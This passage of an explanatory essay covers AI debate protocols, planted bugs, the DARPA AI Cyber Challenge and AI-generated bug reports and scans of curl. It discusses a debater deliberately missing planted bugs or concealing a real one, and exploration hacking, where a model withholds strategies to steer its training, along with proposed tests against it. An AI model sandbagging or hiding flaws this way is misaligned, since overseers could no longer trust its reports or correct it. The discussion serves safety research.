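The researchers replied that repeated "I don't know" answers would count as evidence only with an argument that the planted questions are about as hard as the real one. They don't know how to define this similarity usefully, so they can't make the protocol work. They mentioned a better, forthcoming protocol, presumably prover-estimator debate.

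### When planting is possible

Whether B can plant a question depends on what B can choose. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with two questions about a cryptographic hash function h, which maps two n-bit strings to one n-bit string.

In the first example, B gets a string x and has to find a w for which h(x, w) is a fixed output, such as all zeros. If h behaves like a random function, about 63 per cent of strings x have a suitable w, but finding one takes around 2ⁿ attempts. B can't plant even one question, because it would need a pair x and w that gives all zeros, and cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find such a pair.

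Planting becomes easy if the question specifies both x and an output y, and asks for a w with h(x, w) = y. B can pick x and w at random, calculate y and ask about x and y. This takes one evaluation of h, and nobody who sees only x and y can feasibly tell that B started with an answer.

B can plant a satisfiable formula in a similar way. It picks a value for each variable, then puts "not" in front of variables where needed so that those values make every part of the formula true. B can also plant a group of people who all know one another in a large social network by choosing the group and adding the missing friendships.

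Planting might be possible more generally if we assume that every kind of question comes up about as often as its opposite. B could then choose any map and any route on it that visits no junction twice, and measure the route. If the route is at most 20 kilometres long, B asks whether there is a route of at most 20 kilometres between its two ends. If it is longer, B asks whether there is a route of more than 20 kilometres between them. Either way, B already has an answer to the question, because the route it chose is one.

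But the debaters would then have to answer both kinds of question, including the NP-hard one about long routes. Bounded debaters can't be expected to solve that one, so the assumption doesn't give a usable protocol.

### Planted bugs

Software testers can measure a searcher's detection rate by planting bugs. Suppose the judge has someone plant 20 bugs in copies of a program, and B finds 16 of them but no others. B's detection rate on planted bugs is 16/20, or f = 0.8. If the judge initially thought the program had a 50 per cent chance of containing a bug of its own, the formula for an undetected witness now gives

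0.5 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1/0.6 ≈ 17%

A can no longer claim that the program has no bugs, only that a searcher who finds four out of five bugs of this kind found none. That leaves about a one in six chance that the program has one.

Twenty planted bugs also give only a rough estimate of f. With 16 found, the 95 per cent confidence interval for f runs from about 58 to 92 per cent, so the chance of a remaining bug could be anywhere from 7 to 30 per cent. Planting 200 bugs would narrow this range, but the estimate could still be wrong if the real bugs were different from the planted ones. If B finds 80 per cent of ordinary bugs but only 10 per cent of subtle ones, and a real bug is equally likely to be of either kind, B's detection rate for real bugs is 45 per cent and the chance of a remaining bug is 35 per cent.

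Planting a bug is like the easy hash question, because the tester can choose an input first and then change the code so that the program crashes on it. To find a crashing input for the unchanged program, the tester would have to find a real bug. The judge therefore learns from the test how well B finds the kinds of bugs that the tester thought of.

Somebody who wants to hide a bug can use the same freedom to choose a secret input, calculate its hash and make the program crash whenever an input has that hash. B may notice the strange comparison in the code, but it can't feasibly work out which input triggers the crash. If the author disguises the comparison well enough, B may not notice it.

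The judge also has to make sure that B is trying. If the program has no bug, B's claim is false, and B would benefit if the judge thought it was a poor searcher. B might miss planted bugs on purpose, so the judge should reward it for each one it finds. A debater that can recognise planted bugs could also report all of them but not report a real one.

Buhl and colleagues worry about a related problem called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might conceal a good counterargument by never using it. One proposed test is to stop training A and continue training B against it. If A's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that A wasn't holding back, and the extra training also gives B another chance to find flaws in A's arguments. Another proposal is to estimate how much the untrusted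 model should be able to discover from the best results of a trusted model's many attempts. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to obtain a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking, and they consider this a major gap in their safety case.

### Choosing a restatement

The table includes the certificates and formal proofs described earlier, because A has less reason to weaken its claim when it can find one.

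| Universal question | Claim that A can defend | Support for the claim | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a program work for every date in two centuries? | It works for all 73,049 dates | a test of each date | dates outside the range |
| Is a number prime, or a name missing from a sorted list? | This certificate passes the check | the certificate | nothing, if the check is correct |
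| Does a small, critical program always meet its specification? | This proof passes the proof checker | a formal proof | whether the specification is right, and whether the tools and hardware work |
| Are two algebraic expressions of low degree always equal? | They agree at randomly chosen values | a few random tests | a small chance of error that the judge can calculate |
| Are all of a system's routine answers right, when no single mistake does much harm? | At most one in 1,000 is wrong | 3,000 random checks without a failure, if people can judge the answers | rare triggers, coordinated errors and new kinds of question |
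| Does a function never crash, when its users need only a few kinds of input? | It crashes on none of those inputs | tests or a proof for those inputs, and a check that refuses all others | whether the check will refuse inputs that users need |
| Is a large program free of ordinary bugs? | A searcher who finds 80 per cent of planted bugs found none | planted bugs that resemble real ones | bugs that the searcher missed, especially unfamiliar kinds |
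| Is a large program free of triggers that its author may have hidden? | No hidden trigger exists, if A has a proof | a formal proof that covers every input | without a proof, the question stays open |

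## What bug finding and AI critique show in practice

Software is a good place to test these ideas because a judge can often settle an existential claim about a program by running it. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how well AI systems demonstrate flaws in code, less on how well they refute false reports of flaws, and hardly any on how well they certify that a program has none.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

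DARPA, a research agency of the US military, ran a two-year competition in which automatic systems had to find and fix security flaws in open-source software. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real C and Java projects. They wrote most of these by hand, basing them on old bugs, so that the language models could not just reproduce them from training data.

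To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports total spending of $359,000, or about $152 per success, such as a proof or a patch.

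Between them, seven systems working on the same code found 54 of 63 flaws, or 86 per cent. A judge with only one of them should expect it to miss more. The detection rate also depended heavily on the kind of program. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that tries huge numbers of partly random inputs, on the same flaws. Under favourable conditions it found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which Zhang and colleagues credit mainly to language models' ability to understand code. Neither the fuzzer nor any of the systems found the remaining seven flaws.

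Several of those seven were in a single PDF-reading component, where one flaw hid the others by making the program hang so often that the search never reached them.

Some systems even discarded a witness they had found. One planted flaw crashed the program only the second time it ran on the same input. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that tested the input only once concluded that it was harmless.

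The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. DARPA then paid the finalists to keep looking, and they had found 83 more by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The final didn't test whether a system could recognise sound code. A system that searched thoroughly and found nothing scored the same as one that had stopped working. Eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaw, but the organizers had included them in the hope that the systems would find real flaws, so they didn't know whether the code was sound.

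### Refuting a false report

The final did include a small test of refutation. The organizers sent the teams 13 alerts of the kind that code-scanning tools produce, 8 about real flaws and 5 false. Each system could mark an alert as valid or invalid, or not answer. The table shows the results for five of the systems.

| System | Main evidence for its verdict | Alerts judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
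| Buttercup | a crash that matches the alert | 1 | 1 |
| FuzzingBrain | a crash that matches the alert | 7 | 7 |
| Atlantis | a crash that matches the alert | 8 | 6 |
| BugBuster | a language model's opinion | 13 | 10 |
| Artiphishell | a language model's opinion | 13 | 9 |

The first three systems marked an alert valid when they had a matching crash and otherwise usually gave no answer. They never marked an alert invalid, even though five were false. The two systems that relied on a language model's judgment could reject alerts but made more mistakes. Their 9 or 10 correct answers out of 13 are only slightly better than the 8 they would have got by marking every alert valid, and 13 alerts are too few to say much about either system.

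Atlantis, which won the competition, made both its mistakes by matching a crash to a false alert. A crashing input proves a program has a bug, but not necessarily the bug the alert describes. In a debate, the judge would also have to check that the witness supports the claim under discussion.

### Bug reports without witnesses

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws. According to LWN, it offered 500 dollars for a minor flaw and up to 10,000 for a critical one.

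Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by July 2025 the programme was receiving about two security reports a week. About 20 per cent of that year's reports were "AI slop", his term for worthless text from a language model, and only about 5 per cent had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. At that rate, the maintainers would read about twenty reports over ten weeks to find one vulnerability.

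An unsupported bug report takes a lot of work to reject because it shifts the burden of proof to the maintainer. If someone claims that a function in curl can overflow but gives no input that triggers the overflow, the maintainer can confidently dismiss the report only by working out that no input can.

The bounty made this worse, because senders lost almost nothing by filing a false report. If one report in twenty earned the minimum payment of 500 dollars, each would be worth 25 dollars on average, which is a lot for text that a language model can write in a minute. But in the AI Cyber Challenge, inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score. Theori came third and won 1.5 million dollars, but would have come second and won 3 million without this penalty.

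Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. The project then changed its rules several times.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 January | curl ends the bounty and moves security reports from HackerOne, a reporting platform, to GitHub |
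| 1 March | It returns to HackerOne, still without paying for reports |
| July | It accepts no vulnerability reports for a month, so that the maintainers can rest |
| 26 October | It asks people to report minor and medium flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them |

According to Stenberg, the bounty had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time it ended and had cost the project a little over 100,000 dollars.

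The quality of reports rose sharply within a few months. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of an April 2026 post by Stenberg, puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at about 15 to 16 per cent. By November, Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report had involved AI to some extent. Many now came with a reproducer (a script or program that triggers the flaw). He added that producing one used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work but now takes "just a prompt or two".

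When someone asked what curl had done to cause this, Stenberg (posting as bagder) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better tools probably explain most of the improvement, since a tool that can run code can discard many of its own mistakes before anyone sees them. But curl had also stopped paying for reports shortly before the improvement, which gave people less reason to send bad ones, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

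The curl maintainers' workload grew even as the reports they received improved. In a May 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If about 15 per cent were real, the maintainers were confirming roughly one vulnerability a week, ten times as many as in mid-2025, and rejecting about six reports a week, up from about two.

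Stenberg now advises bug reporters to include a reproducer that the security team can run, and explains that leaving it out pushes the work onto the maintainers. In debate terms, he wants the burden of proof on the person who claims a flaw exists.

### Patches that pass every test

The claim that a patch works is universal, because it means that no input triggers the flaw any longer and that the program still does everything else it did before. Zhang and colleagues measured how often automatic tests accept a patch that doesn't meet this standard.

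Two AI agents were given the 63 flaws from the final to patch, along with an input that triggered each flaw. One agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program still compiled and passed its usual tests, and the known input no longer triggered the flaw. Two people then spent a total of two person-weeks reviewing the patches that passed.

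| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | Patch wrong on review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| An agent designed for security patches | 57 | 26 (46%) |

Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. Others broke something the tests didn't cover. For example, one patch made an image library produce the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Newer models may write better patches, but the tests would have the same gaps.

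This experiment comes closer than the rest of the competition to measuring a claim of absence. Reviewers found that about four in ten of the patches that passed the tests were still wrong. They could also have missed mistakes, so the true share could be higher.

Patch accuracy in the competition itself ranged from 23 to 100 per cent among the five teams for which Zhang and colleagues discuss it. The team that reached 100 per cent ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes before submitting, so it searched for new counterexamples instead of testing only the original one. Zhang and colleagues think this strict filtering helped, but also attribute the result to which flaws the team happened to patch.

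### What earlier reviews of curl had missed

People had already searched curl's code for flaws unusually thoroughly. The project had used fuzzers for years and paid for several audits, and AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the months before May 2026. On 6 May, the maintainers received the results of a scan by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first given only to selected companies because it was skilled at finding security flaws.

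Mythos reviewed about 178,000 lines and listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed". After several hours of checking, the maintainers accepted one. Stenberg concluded that the model was at most slightly better than earlier tools. The results also included a claim of absence, "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found." A memory-safety flaw lets a program use memory incorrectly, for example after releasing it.

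That claim described what the search had found, but it would have been wrong as a description of the code. On 5 August a security researcher reported a memory-safety flaw that, according to curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026), affects every version from 7.44.0 to 8.21.0. Version 7.44.0 came out in 2015 and 8.21.0 in June 2026, so the flaw was in the code that Mythos reviewed. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* describes another flaw, which affects versions up to 8.20.0, the last release before the scan. AISLE's *CVE-2026-10536* credits that discovery to AISLE, whose AI tools the curl project had also used.

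The June release fixed eighteen vulnerabilities, which Stenberg called a record for the project. Mythos had found one of them, which suggests a detection rate of about 6 per cent. The estimate is rough because some flaws may have entered the code after the scan, or the maintainers may have fixed some before it. The comparison is also unfavourable to Mythos, because it sets one scan against everything that many other people and tools found over several weeks.

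One of the eighteen flaws had been in curl since version 7.7, released in 2001, according to OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932*. For about 25 years, reviewers could truthfully have said they knew of no such flaw. The researcher who found it works for AISLE.

In September an Anthropic scanner found a more serious flaw, which could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. It may have entered the code after May, so it is weaker evidence against the Mythos scan than the flaw from 2015.

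By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg. It had published 188 in its entire history up to the Mythos scan in May. The pace increased because more people were searching the code with better tools and finding flaws that earlier searches had missed, not because the code had suddenly become worse.

The earlier reviews still had some value. Both memory-safety flaws that contradict the Mythos result are low-severity, and neither affects the curl command-line tool. One of them requires an option that hardly anybody uses. A claim that curl had no easily exploited flaw in its most common functions would have held up much better than a claim that it had no flaws at all. But even in code this thoroughly reviewed, a failed search by a strong AI system was weak evidence about whether minor flaws remained.

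### When the judge has to give an opinion

A reproducer can show that a program misbehaves, but people still have to decide whether the misbehaviour matters. The table gives the maintainers' verdicts on three searches of curl in 2026. The engineer, from the security firm Trail of Bits, spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models. The scanner is a service that Anthropic provides for open-source projects.

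| Search | Reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May | 5 vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
| Engineer's review, June | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 by 12 June | the rest not yet confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 | 36 ordinary bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 completely wrong |

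The June figures come from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

The scanner's accuracy depends on which claim is being judged. Of its 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) were right that curl had a bug, but only 5 (11 per cent) were right that it had a vulnerability. The same reproducers supported both claims. Stenberg adds that the project had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so the scanner might have done better under the old rules. The report that was completely wrong recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

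These figures show how many of each search's claims survived. They don't give a detection rate, the share of existing flaws that a search found, because nobody knows how many flaws curl had. The AI Cyber Challenge could measure a detection rate because its organizers knew about 63 of the flaws. A low share of false alarms can't substitute for a detection rate, because a scanner that reported only its highest-confidence finding might never raise a false alarm and still miss nearly every flaw.

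A researcher found that in certain circumstances curl accepted a security certificate it should have rejected. The maintainers agreed that this was a bug and fixed it in December 2025, but they didn't count it as a vulnerability because they thought it was too unlikely to harm anyone. In February the researcher appealed to MITRE, the organization that settles such disputes, and in June MITRE sided with the maintainers. More testing could not have settled the dispute, because both sides already agreed on what the program did.

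When a debate is about a research plan or a contract, there may be no program to run. The reading-comprehension debates of Guan and Hou had none. Language models judged each final subclaim by majority vote over several verdicts, but the resulting rewards were still only weakly related to whether the debaters were right.

They also ran debates on 300 questions, without any training, to see how much the estimator's scores varied by chance. A few scores looked perfect, but only because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability, which left the program with nothing to score.

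The experiment measured how close the estimator's probabilities were to the judges' verdicts, not how often a debater showed a real flaw, refuted a false accusation or correctly certified that an argument had no flaw. Guan and Hou recommend that future experiments begin with final subclaims that a program can check, such as whether a passage contains a certain quotation, and add deliberately hidden flaws only once training works.

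That would make reading comprehension more like the bug-finding cases, at least for existential claims. A debater can quote the sentence that explains why a character left home. But if the claim is that the story never explains why, two people who have read the whole story carefully may still disagree about whether a hint in the third chapter counts as an explanation.
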